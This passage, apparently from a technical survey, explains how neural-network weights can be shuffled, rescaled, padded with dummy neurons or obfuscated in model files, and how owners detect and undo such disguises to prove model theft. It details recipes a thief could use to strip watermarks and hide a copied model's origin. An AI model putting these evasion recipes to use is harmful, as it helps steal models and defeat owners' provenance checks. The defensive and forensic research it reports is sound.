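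DeepEclipse has an advanced version for owners who do look further. It merges H⁻¹ into the next layer, whose weights A₂ become H⁻¹A₂. This removes any ReLU between the two original layers, so the network's function changes. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points in the digit network. The watermark match was below 50% for all eight schemes in tests where an owner suspected a disguise and tried to reshape the altered weights to fit the watermark reader.

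If the columns of A are linearly independent, an owner who still has the original weights could calculate H from A and AH, multiply it by H⁻¹A₂, and check whether the result is their own A₂. The researchers anticipate attempts to solve for H and suggest adding more layers and decoy inverses to mislead the owner.

For convolutional layers, the basic version surrounds each filter with a frame of zeros, which an inspector can cut off. The advanced version fills the frame with noise and rescales the layer. In tests on an image classifier, this lowered accuracy by up to 3.7 points.

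A developer can therefore use an arbitrary secret matrix without harming the network only where there is nothing non-linear between two steps, and there the attacker can multiply the steps together. A ReLU between the steps would prevent this, but then the secret matrix can only reorder and rescale the neurons, which the attacker undoes by scaling and sorting.

### Matching neurons with a reference copy

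Sorting works badly if someone has trained one of the copies further, because small changes to the weights can put the neurons in a different order. If a reference copy is available, it is safer to pair each neuron with the most similar one in that copy. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Positive scaling doesn't change it, so the attacker doesn't have to rescale the weights first.

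In the example above, (3, 4) in copy A has a similarity of 0.6 with (0.5, 0) and 1 with (6, 8), while (1, 0) has similarities of 1 and 0.6 with the same two vectors. The correct pairing totals 2 and the wrong one 1.2. Finding the pairing with the highest total is an assignment problem, as it was for attention heads. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, solves it in roughly 450 million steps at most for 768 neurons. Git Re-Basin made this kind of matching well known in 2022 as a way to merge separately trained networks.

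An attacker who has a reference copy, such as the public checkpoint a disguised model came from, can also restore the original order by matching the two. Without a reference copy, the original order and scale stay unknown, but they don't affect what the network computes. They matter to the owner of a watermark at fixed positions in the weights, but the owner normally has the original to match against.

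Shuffling can fail even when the attacker never sees the weight file. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, studied systems in which a server computes the linear layers on encrypted data and returns noisy results in shuffled order. For a layer with d inputs, d + 1 queries were enough to exactly recover a summary of the layer that does not depend on the order of its outputs.

### Testing whether two language models share an origin

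A company can fine-tune someone else's language model and claim to have trained its own. If it doesn't disguise the weights, comparing them directly with the original's will usually expose the copying. In *HuRef*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues treated all the weights of a model as one vector and found that later training barely changed its direction. Models descended from LLaMA-7B had a high cosine similarity to it, while independently trained models had a similarity of almost zero.

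Shuffling breaks this comparison. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes four kinds of shuffle applied to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with three random seeds. Direct similarity fell clearly, and it fell most when the shuffle included the residual stream.

HuRef avoids this problem by comparing products of matrices. In E W_Q W_Kᵀ Eᵀ, for example, every secret matrix cancels with its inverse, whether the thief has reordered the residual stream or inserted a matrix S between queries and keys. HuRef uses three such products to generate pictures of dogs, which look similar for related models. In a test, 72 college-educated people answered 51 questions each and got 94.74% of them right.

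Published results conflict on whether HuRef's score survives shuffling. *REEF* (2024) reports that it drops to nearly zero, but *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* reports that it stays stable. The algebra supports the later result. The score may have dropped in the REEF experiment because the columns of each matrix were reordered but not the matching rows of the next, which would keep the products from cancelling. That mismatch would also break the model, making it useless to a thief.

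The products can be reduced further to their singular values, because neither S nor a rotation of the stream changes the singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues) builds a fingerprint from these values, and *SELF* (2025) uses both singular values and eigenvalues. In SELF's tests, shuffling the whole model changed the fingerprint by 0.0049, and inserting matrices changed it by at most 0.0259. The method still identified the source model each time.

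A court cannot tell from a fingerprint score how likely a match is to be a coincidence. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) calculate a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would agree at least this strongly. They pair the neurons of two models by similarity. If one model descends from the other, neuron 1 should pair with neuron 1, neuron 2 with neuron 2, and so on, whereas the neurons of unrelated models should pair in a random order. They tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. The p-values were extremely small for all 69 related pairs, including those with a model that had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens.

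A thief can defeat this test by shuffling the neurons at the end. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test for gated feed-forward layers, which compute (σ(XW₁) ∘ XW₂)W₃. A shuffle must reorder W₁ and W₂ in the same way to keep the model working. The test pairs the two models' neurons once by the outputs of XW₁ and once by those of XW₂. If the models are related, the two pairings agree, however the thief shuffled the neurons. Rotating the residual stream doesn't affect the test either, because the rotation cancels before these outputs.

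The second test doesn't give exact p-values, but its results behaved like p-values. The results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, and the result for every related pair was at most 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the limit of the computer's number format. The researchers then took Vicuna, a model fine-tuned from Llama 2, and replaced its feed-forward layers with newly trained imitations. The test still detected the connection to Llama 2 in every layer.

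Flipping the signs of all of W₂ and W₃ is simpler and might work better for a thief. The test looks for outputs that point in the same direction, so the flip would probably defeat it without changing the model's function. A tester could fix this by ignoring signs.

*AWM*, by Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), ignores signs. It first solves an assignment problem on the token vectors to find how a thief has reordered the residual stream and which signs have changed. Then it compares the query and key matrices with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure based on inner products. *AttnDiff* (2026) proves that rotating or reordering the features does not change CKA, but notes that a general invertible matrix can change it.

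AWM perfectly separated 60 related pairs of models from 90 unrelated pairs, even when a model had received 5.5 trillion tokens of further training. With each method's threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, HuRef found 86.7% of the related pairs and REEF found 30%. REEF also relies on CKA, but applies it to the models' internal activations, and it gave some unrelated pairs similarities above 95%. A test that is unaffected by shuffling may therefore still lead to false accusations of copying. The related models were not deliberately disguised, so AWM's perfect score is evidence only about ordinary retraining. Its assignment step looks only for reordering and sign changes, so a thief could probably evade it by applying an arbitrary rotation to the residual stream.

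Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, allow for such rotations. Their method, MDIR, calculates the rotation that best turns one model's token vectors into the other's, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the nearest reordering. If t measures how closely the two agree and n is the width of the stream, the p-value is approximately

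n! · e^(−t²/2)

The factor n! corrects for choosing the best of n! possible orders. For related models, t grows in proportion to n, so the second factor soon outweighs n!. If a thief has used an arbitrary rotation, no reordering will come close to undoing it, and the tester has to apply the calculated rotation to the other layers and see whether they match.

To test MDIR, Zhang and Goldstein deleted the token vectors of Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained new ones with a different vocabulary. After 1.64 billion tokens of training the result was not significant, but after 4.82 billion the method correctly matched all 896 dimensions of the stream, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁸¹³. They also added noise as large as the weights themselves to the token vectors of Qwen3-0.6B. The model's score on a multiple-choice exam fell from 50.4% to 27.1%, close to guessing, while t kept 99.8% of its maximum value, so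 noise would ruin a stolen model long before it hid the model's origin. They warn that some combinations of transformations might still escape their method.

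## How are dummy neurons hidden among real ones, and how are they found?

Dummy neurons are hard to spot when their weights look ordinary and their contributions cancel out. But the best-known constructions give several neurons in a layer incoming weights that are multiples of one another. Two published algorithms use this pattern to remove the dummy neurons and restore the network to its original size. The remaining weights may still be reordered and rescaled, so the owner usually can't read a watermark stored in them without comparing the network with the original.

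In this research, a thief disguises a stolen model, and the owner tries to undo the disguise to prove the theft. The algebra is the same when a developer adds dummy neurons to protect a model, as VeilNN does.

### Why a thief adds neurons that do nothing

Many schemes read a watermark from weights in fixed positions. In an early scheme that Yan and colleagues describe, the owner averages the filters (small grids of weights that slide across an image) in one convolutional layer and writes the result as a list of numbers. Multiplying this list by a secret matrix gives one number for each bit of the watermark, positive for 1 and negative for 0.

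Suppose the layer has 64 input channels, the convolutional counterpart of neurons, and each filter is 3 by 3. The list then has 576 numbers, and the secret matrix has 576 columns. If a thief adds three dummy channels, the list grows to 603 numbers, too many to multiply by the matrix.

Older ways for a thief to remove a watermark include deleting weights until it disappears, which also ruins the model's accuracy, and training the model further, which takes data and computing power. Adding dummy neurons leaves every output unchanged and requires no further training. The thief also doesn't need to know which watermark the owner used.

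### Three ways to build a dummy neuron

Yan and colleagues give three constructions, which they call NeuronZero, NeuronClique and NeuronSplit:

- A zero neuron has incoming weights (and a bias) that are all zero, or outgoing weights that are all zero. Either it produces nothing, or the next layer ignores what it produces. Its other weights can be anything.
- A cancelling group consists of neurons with the same incoming weights, whose outgoing weights add up to zero. Take three neurons with outgoing weights 2, −5 and 3. If each of them produces 7, the next layer receives 14 − 35 + 21 = 0.
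- A split neuron is a real neuron that the thief has replaced with several copies. The copies keep its incoming weights and divide up its outgoing weight. For example, the thief can divide an outgoing weight of 6 into 1.5 and 4.5. If the original neuron produced 7, the next layer still receives 10.5 + 31.5 = 42.

A neuron usually has many outgoing weights, one for each neuron in the next layer, and the sums must be correct for each of those next-layer neurons separately. The thief can choose all but one of the weights in a group at random, then set the last one to make the sum correct.

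By Sussmann's theorem, these are essentially the only cases in which a tanh network with one hidden layer could compute the same function with fewer neurons. ReLU networks allow more cases, which are explained later in this section.

### Making the dummies look real

Zero neurons are easy to recognise from their rows or columns of zeros. Cancelling groups and split neurons have ordinary weights, but an owner could find them by searching for neurons with identical incoming weights. The thief therefore rescales each neuron, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

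The table shows this for the cancelling group above, which has incoming weights (3, 4). The thief doubles one neuron's incoming weights and halves another's. The last column shows the result after the owner scales each neuron's incoming weights to length one.

| Neuron | As built | After the thief's scaling | After the owner's scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4), outgoing 2 | (6, 8), outgoing 1 | (0.6, 0.8), outgoing 10 |
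| 2 | (3, 4), outgoing −5 | (1.5, 2), outgoing −10 | (0.6, 0.8), outgoing −25 |
| 3 | (3, 4), outgoing 3 | (3, 4), outgoing 3 | (0.6, 0.8), outgoing 15 |

After the thief's scaling, no two neurons have the same incoming weights, and the outgoing weights add up to −6 instead of zero. The thief then shuffles the layer, so the members of a group are no longer next to each other.

Yan and colleagues make the dummy neurons harder to spot by working from the last hidden layer towards the input. Suppose neurons A and B belong to a cancelling group in the second hidden layer, and both have an incoming weight of 6 from the same neuron in the first. When the thief later splits that neuron in two, A can receive weights of 1.5 and 4.5 while B receives 2 and 4. The totals still match, but the incoming weights of A and B are no longer equal or even proportional.

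In convolutional networks, the thief can also surround the filters with a frame of noise, as in DeepEclipse, but without losing accuracy. The thief first splits every channel into two copies. In the next layer's filters, the frame for one copy contains random numbers, and the frame for the other contains the same numbers with opposite signs. Since both copies produce the same values, the frames' effects cancel.

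### The effect on nine watermarks

Yan and colleagues tested the attack on nine published watermarking schemes. Five store the watermark in the weights or in the pattern of connections, two in the values neurons produce for chosen inputs, and two in layers that work properly only with the owner's secret key. The models classified images, generated images or wrote captions, and none performed worse after the attack.

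Eight of the nine reading procedures could not run on the enlarged models. To make the test fairer, the researchers added a repair step that deletes the neurons with the smallest average weights until the layer has the expected size. They then measured the bit error rate, the share of watermark bits that come out wrong, which is about 50% for random guessing. For most schemes, the error rate passed the threshold at which a watermark counts as removed, usually with fewer than 5% dummy neurons. With the DeepIPR scheme, adding 50% more neurons turned the hidden text "this is my signature" into gibberish, with 51.25% of the bits wrong.

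One scheme, which hides a QR code in the pattern of weights that remain after the network is compressed, held up much better. Adding 1% dummy neurons made the code unreadable, but the watermark survived once the repair step had corrected the size. The weakness was mostly in the procedure for reading the code, which the scheme's designers could fix.

The researchers also tried DeepJudge, a test for copied models that measures how far apart two models' internal values are. After the repair step, zero neurons and cancelling groups pushed all four distances above the limit for recognising a copy, but split neurons left all four well below it. One distance was 0.03, against a limit of 1.79. DeepJudge could therefore still expose a thief who used only split neurons.

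### What an owner can undo

How much of this an owner can reverse depends on what the owner knows. Yan and colleagues consider three cases.

An owner who suspects dummy neurons but doesn't know how the thief made them can search for neurons with unusual weights. The researchers tried two standard methods of finding outliers, one based on clustering and the other on singular values. Both found zero neurons most easily. Split neurons were the hardest to find because their weights have the same distribution as those of real neurons.

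An owner who knows the constructions, but does not have the original model, can remove the dummy neurons with an algorithm that goes through the layers from first to last:

1. Scale each neuron's incoming weights to length one and adjust its outgoing weights to match.
2. Merge all neurons that now have the same incoming weights, and add up their outgoing weights.
3. Delete every neuron whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero.

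In the table above, the three neurons merge into one neuron whose outgoing weight is 10 − 25 + 15 = 0, so the owner deletes it. The two halves of a split neuron merge back into one. Starting from the first layer also undoes the camouflage between layers. Once the owner has merged the split neuron in the first layer, A and B both receive 6 from it again, so they match.

The algorithm removed all the dummy neurons in the researchers' tests, but it didn't restore the watermarks. Their error rates, rescaled so that a watermark counts as removed above 50%, were between 51.79% and 62.37% for the nine schemes. The owner had a network of the right size but did not know the original scale of its weights.

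An owner who also has the original model can use it to restore the order and scale. Yan and colleagues argue that this would recover the watermark, but they didn't test it.

The algorithm is more effective against a developer's disguise than the watermark results suggest. Removing the dummy neurons is enough for an attacker who wants to study or retrain the model, since neither task requires the original order and scale.

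### CANON: testing neurons by what they do

In March 2026, Jiang and colleagues published CANON, which finds dummy neurons mainly by running the network and comparing what the neurons produce. It is meant for networks with branches, where one layer can feed several others and a change in one place has to fit everywhere else. It works as follows:

1. Trace the network to find out which later layers use the output of each layer.
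2. Run a fixed set of inputs, called probes, through the network. For each channel and probe, record one number, such as the channel's average value after ReLU.
3. Write down for each probe whether the channel was on (1) or off (0). This string of bits is the channel's activity signature. Put channels with the same signature in the same bucket.
4. Within each bucket, test whether the recorded numbers of two channels are proportional. CANON estimates the factor from the median ratio and accepts the pair if the remaining error is small.
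5. Add up the outgoing weights of each group of proportional channels, taking the factors into account. If the sum is close to zero in every later layer that uses them, drop the whole group. Otherwise, keep one channel and merge the others into it.
6. Rewrite the later layers to fit the shorter list of channels.

For example, suppose four probes give (2, 0, 4, 6) for channel A, (1, 0, 2, 3) for channel B and (5, 0, 1, 2) for channel C. All three have the signature 1011. B is always half of A, but C is not proportional to either, so only A and B form a group. If the next layer multiplies A by 1.5 and B by 9, their combined contribution is 1.5A + 9 × 0.5A = 6A, and CANON keeps A with a weight of 6. If the weights are instead 3 and −6, the contributions cancel and CANON drops both channels.

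The rewriting step uses a matrix M that expresses the old channels in terms of the new ones:

old channels = M × new channels, so W → WM

In the example, M is the column (1, 0.5), and the next layer's weights W = (1.5, 9) become WM = 6. CANON makes this replacement in every later layer that uses the channels.

Branches add further constraints. A residual connection adds the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one, channel by channel, so CANON has to give both outputs the same channel layout. If it removed channel 7 from only one of them, the addition would pair up the wrong channels. Concatenation places the channels of several branches side by side, so CANON can shorten each branch on its own and then place the branches' matrices as blocks along the diagonal of a larger matrix.

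Two channels could agree on all the probes and still differ on other inputs, so CANON also checks whether their weights are proportional.

CANON cannot carry a change of layout through attention or LayerNorm, because these operations mix channels, so it cannot change the layout of a transformer's residual stream. Neurons inside a feed-forward layer sit between two ordinary matrices, so the same tests should work there, at least with ReLU. But Jiang and colleagues tested only convolutional networks.

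### How full is the full recovery?

Jiang and colleagues tested four convolutional networks: ResNet-18 and EfficientNet, which use residual additions, and InceptionV3 and DenseNet, which use concatenation. They trained the networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the same nine watermarking schemes as the 2023 study. They then enlarged each layer by 20% with zero neurons, cancelling groups, split neurons or one of two mixtures. They also shuffled channels and rescaled them by factors between 0.6 and 1.4. Their splitting is simpler than the original because every copy gets an equal share of the outgoing weight. CANON adds up the shares whatever their sizes, so uneven shares should make little difference.

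The researchers report full recovery in all 180 combinations of network, watermark and attack, with no change in accuracy. CANON usually took about ten seconds, and mostly less than a minute, on a server with two graphics processors. The mixtures took longest. When they ran CANON on 36 watermarked models without dummy neurons, it removed no weights, and the models' watermark scores changed by at most 3.91 percentage points.

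MNIST is an easy task, but CANON also passed the experiment with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 categories, even when the attack doubled the width of each layer. This makes sense because the method relies on the network's structure, not on what the images show.

However, the claim of full recovery depends on having the original model. CANON removes the dummy channels without it, but the test of success matches each channel in the watermarked layers to one in the clean original, allowing for changes in order and scale. On ResNet-18, the largest difference after matching rounded to zero at four decimal places. With this match, every watermark scored as high as before the attack.

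The researchers also read the watermarks directly from CANON's output, without matching it to the original. For eight of the nine schemes, the share of correct bits was between 0.33 and 0.61, about as bad as before CANON was applied. Only RIGA, which reads the watermark with a small trained network, scored well, at 0.90 to 0.99.

The lost order and scale explain much of this. In a further test on ResNet-18, the researchers left out the deliberate shuffling and rescaling. After CANON removed zero neurons or cancelling groups, five of the schemes gave a perfect score without the original. With split neurons, the scores apart from RIGA's were still only 0.55 to 0.63, because merging the copies can itself change the channels' order or scale.

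CANON therefore confirms the earlier result on larger and more complicated networks. An owner can remove the dummy neurons without the original model but generally needs the original to read the watermark. This is a small obstacle in a dispute, because owners normally keep their originals. But an owner who can match every channel of a suspect model to a channel in their own has already shown that one was copied from the other, so the watermark adds little.

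### Dummy groups without proportional weights

Both removal algorithms look for proportional neurons, and a ReLU network can contain dummy groups that have none. For any number z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. It follows that these six neurons always add up to zero:

ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = 0

For the inputs (3, −5), the six terms are 3, 0, 0, −5, 0 and 2. No neuron's incoming weights are a positive multiple of another's, so scaling and merging would leave the group in place. CANON would probably miss it too, since the neurons switch on for different inputs.

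An owner who expects such groups can still find them with linear algebra. The owner runs many inputs through the network, records each neuron's output in a layer, and checks whether any neuron's output is always a fixed combination of the others'. If so, the owner can delete that neuron and adjust the outgoing weights of the others to compensate. In the example, this adjustment sets the other five outgoing weights to zero, so the whole group can be deleted. The calculation is standard and fast, even for layers with thousands of neurons.

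This method finds any group of neurons whose contributions cancel before the next activation function. To evade it, the thief or developer needs dummy neurons that send the next layer a non-zero signal that a later ReLU always erases. One example is a small subnetwork that ends in a ReLU neuron whose sum is never positive. Proving that the subnetwork does nothing requires showing that no input switches this last neuron on.

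### Hard in the worst case, easy for a known recipe

No known algorithm can quickly settle this question for every network. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved a result which implies that it is NP-hard to decide whether a ReLU network's output is ever positive, even with one hidden layer. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as thousands of well-known puzzles and planning problems for which nobody has found an algorithm that is always fast. In *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, Czumaj and Sohler (2025) proved that the problem is also NP-hard when the inputs can only be 0 or 1.

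*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows how the difficulty grows with the number of inputs. The obvious method is to list all the regions of the input space in which the same neurons are on, and check each one. A network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons has at most roughly nᵈ regions. For 100 neurons, that is 10,000 regions with two inputs and 10²⁰ with ten. The paper proves that no method can do much better in general, under a widely used assumption about the difficulty of logic puzzles.

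Their proof builds a hard case from a graph in which every point has one of k colours. The problem is to decide whether the graph contains k points, one of each colour, that are all joined to one another. The network has one input for each colour, and the input's value selects a point. Groups of three ReLU neurons produce spikes that reach 1 if an input selects a real point or if two selected points are joined. With three colours, the spikes add up to 6 for some input if the graph contains the required triangle, and to at most 5 if it doesn't. The network then subtracts 5 and applies ReLU, so it outputs zero for every input exactly when there is no such triangle. Three colours are easy to check, but the search becomes very slow as the number of colours grows.

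A developer could in principle add such a subnetwork to a model, using a graph that has no solution. But worst-case hardness only means that some networks are hard to analyse, and those may not include the ones a particular recipe produces. Although the general problem is NP-hard, an owner can find the dummy neurons that Yan and colleagues' recipe adds by scaling and sorting, because the recipe always produces proportional weights at the first layer it changes.

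The developer also has to know that the added neurons do nothing, because otherwise the neurons might damage the model. A secure disguise would need a method for generating subnetworks that the developer knows do nothing, but that are nearly all hard for anyone else to analyse. Cryptographers require the same of the problems behind encryption, but the hardness proofs above don't provide such a method.

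An attacker doesn't need a proof. If a neuron stays off for 100,000 varied inputs, the attacker can delete it and check that the model still works. The neuron might be real and matter for some rare input, but few thieves would mind that risk. In theory, an approximate answer can also take far less computation. For the networks they study, Czumaj and Sohler give a randomized test that doesn't need to inspect more weights as the network grows. With a probability of at least two thirds, it accepts a network that always outputs zero and rejects one that is far from doing so. A network is "far" if making it output zero on almost all inputs would require changing more than a chosen fraction of it.

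A thief might instead add a little noise, so that the dummy neurons only nearly cancel. Detecting nearly redundant neurons is hard in general. In tanh networks with one hidden layer, Sussmann's conditions give a quick test for exactly redundant neurons, but *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether small changes to the weights would make such a network compressible to a given number of neurons. Copies with a little noise still lie close together, however, and an owner can find them by allowing a larger error when comparing neurons. More noise hides the copies better but also changes the model's answers more, unless the neurons contribute so little that the owner can simply delete them.

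## Can a model file hide the network's real layers?

A model file can show false layer names, shapes and connections, because the developer also ships the software that runs the model and can program it to ignore them. But that software still has to compute the real layers on the attacker's device, so the attacker can watch it run and copy the weights. Some tools therefore change the layers themselves, by splitting them, fusing them, or scaling one layer and correcting for it in another. Attackers can undo most of these changes with simple algebra. Giving every device a different version can still help against attacks that must be tailored to one particular copy.

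### A file that misdescribes the network

A TensorFlow Lite (.tflite) file lists each of the network's layers with its type (such as Conv2D for a convolution), output shape, input sources, and weights. Attackers can feed this list to a converter that rebuilds the network in a format suited to further attacks. One converter, REOM, converted 92.6% of 244 real TensorFlow Lite models, according to Tsiatsikas and colleagues. Attackers can also use the list to search public collections for a similar model and use that model to build adversarial examples.

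Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, present a tool that falsifies the list in five ways:

- **Random names.** Every layer gets its own meaningless name, so a convolution might appear as "Tozwyu".
- **Weights in code.** The tool moves the weights out of the model file and into the compiled code that runs each layer.
- **False shapes.** The file gives random output shapes, or gives every layer the largest shape in the network.
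- **Fake shortcuts.** The file shows connections between layers that don't exist.
- **Unused layers.** The file lists extra layers whose outputs have no effect.

The app still works because it comes with a modified copy of the TensorFlow Lite library. This copy contains the convolution code under the name "Tozwyu" and ignores the false shapes and connections.

The researchers applied the tool to ten models and found no change in their outputs on 1,000 random inputs. With 20 fake shortcuts and 20 unused layers, the models ran about 1% slower and used about 20% more memory. Storage was the larger overhead. The library and model together grew by 3.2 to 59.8 MB because the library needs separate code for each renamed layer.

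The tool also stopped three converters, each of which had converted at least nine of the ten models before the tool disguised them. This is weak evidence that the tool hides much, because each of its five techniques stopped all three converters on its own. Even adding fake shortcuts did so, though it leaves the weights in the file. The converters evidently fail on any file that departs from the standard, and an attacker can write a better converter.

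The search for similar public models is a more informative test. It found the right match for eight of the ten original models. Used alone, moving the weights into code cut the correct matches to two, while each of the other four techniques left them at eight. With all five combined, the search found none.

### Watching the layers run

Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could take the modified library apart, but expected this to require a lot of manual work. A year later, an overlapping team automated the attack. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DynaMO*, describe a tool called DLModelExplorer, which relies on instrumentation: it inserts its own code into the running program to record or change what the program does. The attack works as follows:

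1. Read the random layer names from the model file. The library uses the same names to find the code for each layer, so they lead the attacker to that code.
2. Run the model on a test input and record each layer's weights as the library loads them. TensorFlow Lite is open source, so the attacker knows which function to watch.
3. Make one layer at a time copy its input straight to its output. If this changes nothing, the layer is fake.
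4. Work out the type of each remaining layer. For layers with weights, the shapes usually give it away. For example, a convolution with 3-by-3 filters, no padding and a step of one pixel turns an image 224 pixels wide into one 222 pixels wide. For layers without weights, the tool tries a list of known operations on the recorded input until one gives the recorded output.

False shapes and fake shortcuts are even easier to undo. The running program has to use arrays of the real sizes, and TensorFlow Lite has an official function for reading those sizes. To find fake shortcuts, the attacker removes each shortcut in turn and checks whether the model still works.

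On the same ten models, DLModelExplorer recovered 98.76% of the sets of weights and distinguished real layers from fake ones with 99.89% accuracy. It took 5 to 20 minutes per model and needed at most two runs of the network for each layer.

A developer can also compile the whole network into a program that needs no separate model file or standard library. But the decompiler *NeuroDeX* (2025) recovers nearly identical models from standard compiled programs, although disguising the machine code could defeat parts of its method, according to the paper.

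Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for Deep Neural Network Binaries with Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Obfuscation*, take this route with a tool called FLOB. It replaces simple arithmetic with equivalent formulas that mix arithmetic and operations on individual bits, such as

x − y = (x ⊕ y) − 2(¬x ∧ y)

Here ⊕ marks the bits where the two numbers differ, and ¬x ∧ y marks the bits that are 1 in y and 0 in x. For 5 − 3, or 101 − 011 in binary, the first term is 110 (6) and the second is twice 010 (4), so subtracting gives 2. A decompiler called BTD reconstructed every function in the undisguised programs, but only 4.51% of them after FLOB was applied. With an earlier disguise, NeuroShield, it reconstructed about 37%.

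FLOB probably hides a layer's type better than its weights. In the worked example, the program converts ordinary numbers to a longer format just before a disguised addition and converts the result back. An attacker who records these conversions sees the same numbers as without the disguise. The longer format also uses 2,240 bits per number instead of the usual 64, which is likely to make the arithmetic much slower.

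### Extra layers that take part in the computation

A layer that does nothing fails the copying test, so newer tools add or rearrange layers that affect the output. In the formulas below, x is a row of inputs and a layer computes xW + b.

The simplest addition is an identity layer, whose weight matrix I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that xI = x. The developer can place one after a ReLU and follow it with a second ReLU, which leaves the already non-negative numbers unchanged. An attacker who has the weights can recognize this matrix and delete the layer.

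VeilNN, the scheme from October 2026 that gives each user a different disguise, makes this harder to see by using several layers side by side. Zhang and colleagues choose them so that their outputs add up to the original input. With two layers and no biases, this means

xW₁ + xW₂ = x, where W₁ + W₂ = I

For example, W₁ could have the rows (0.3, 2) and (−1, 4), and W₂ the rows (0.7, −2) and (1, −3). Neither resembles an identity matrix, but an attacker who adds them gets the identity and can remove both layers.

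VeilNN can also split a real layer by putting some of its neurons in one new layer and the rest in another. If W_A and W_B are the matching columns of W, then

xW + b = [xW_A + b_A, xW_B + b_B]

The brackets mean that the network joins the two results side by side. In the small network from the first section, each of the two middle neurons would get its own layer. To undo the split, the attacker looks for layers that take the same input and whose outputs the network joins, then recombines their matrices.

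Fusion does the reverse. It combines two unrelated layers, with inputs x_A and x_B, into one layer that reads both:

[x_A, x_B] × [ W_A 0 ]
[ 0 W_B ] = [x_A W_A, x_B W_B]

where the two rows in brackets on the right of × form a single matrix. The large blocks of zeros give the fusion away. Shuffling the rows and columns scatters the zeros, but the attacker can still trace which inputs affect which outputs and separate the two groups.

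As with DeepEclipse, the attacker can multiply together any successive layers that have no activation function between them:

(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂ = x(W₁W₂) + (b₁W₂ + b₂)

This removes any chain of extra linear layers, whatever their weights. It may also merge layers that were separate in the original design, such as the two narrow linear layers that some networks use in place of a wide one to save memory. The attacker can't tell from the product alone whether the designer or the disguise added the second layer. But the attacker can tell from the product's rank (the number of non-zero singular values) that two narrow layers would compute the same function, and so can use that design anyway.

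### Scaling one layer and correcting a later one

DynaMO multiplies the weights and biases of one layer by a secret number a and builds the correction into the weights of a later layer. If the correction were a separate step in the code, an attacker could read 1/a there and restore the original weights. KeyObf, a scheme from *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), uses the same method.

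For n successive linear layers, the changes are

W₁ → aW₁, Wₙ → Wₙ/a, and bᵢ → abᵢ for every layer except the last

Suppose three layers with one neuron each compute 2x + 1, then 3u + 4, then 5v + 6, where u and v are the results of the previous layers. For x = 1, they give 3, 13 and 71. Scaling the first two results by a = 0.5 changes the layers to x + 0.5, 3u + 2 and 10v + 6. They now give 1.5, 6.5 and 71, so an attacker who watches the first two layers sees half the original values, while the final output stays the same.

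An ordinary ReLU lets the scaling through, as the section on symmetries explained. But some mobile networks use a clipped version, such as ReLU6, which also replaces any number above 6 with 6. Here the tools insert a layer with the weights (1/a)I and apply the clipped ReLU again:

ReLU6((1/a) × ReLU6(az)) = ReLU6(z), for a between 0 and 1

With a = 0.5, a sum of 5 becomes 2.5 and then 5 again. A sum of 8 becomes 4 and then 8, which the second ReLU6 cuts to 6, as in the original network. With a = 2, a sum of 5 would become 10, the first ReLU6 would cut it to 6, and the inserted layer would return 3 instead of 5.

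DLModelExplorer's copying test fails on the inserted layers. If the attacker makes one of them copy its input, the correction disappears and the model's output changes, so the tool classifies the layer as real. DLModelExplorer recognised only 0.5% of DynaMO's added layers.

However, DLModelExplorer tests layers only by their effect on the output and doesn't examine the weights it extracts. An inserted layer of this kind is easy to spot in those weights because it has the same number all along the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The attacker can multiply the previous layer's weights and biases by that number and delete the inserted layer. If no other pair affects these layers, this restores the original weights, up to rounding. If a pair has only linear layers in between, the attacker can multiply the layers together, and the factor a cancels even if the attacker doesn't know which layers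 the developer paired.

Branches in the network limit where the developer can put the correction. If two branches produce 3 and 4 and the network adds them, halving only the 3 gives 5.5 instead of 7. KeyObf therefore either corrects the scaling before the branches meet or applies the same factor to all of them. This limit also leaves an attacker fewer places to search for the correction.

### What the extraction rates count

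Song and colleagues used DLModelExplorer to compare the three tools on six networks that classify small colour photographs. The last column gives the increase in running time over the undisguised networks.

| Scheme | Weights extracted | Average running time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 208.65 ms | |
| ModelObfuscator | 97.76% | 335.00 ms | 61% |
| DynaMO | 51.60% | 388.00 ms | 86% |
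| KeyObf | 48.90% | 391.31 ms | 88% |

The extraction rate measures something narrower than the share of the model that a thief can steal. The DynaMO study, which introduced the measure, counts a layer's set of weights as extracted only if every number in it is within 0.0001 of the original. If a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.4 in the disguised model and the tool correctly reads 0.4, the whole set still counts as a failure.

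A rate near 50% therefore mainly shows that the developer scaled about half of the sets of weights. An attacker who copies everything, including the scaled weights and inserted layers, gets a complete DynaMO model that works as well as the original. With KeyObf, the attacker also needs a user key that supplies part of each correction, but an authorised user's device must have this key to run the model. The small gap between KeyObf and DynaMO is little evidence of which is safer, because it could reflect how many layers each tool scaled. A more useful test would convert the extracted and original weights to a canonical form before comparing them.

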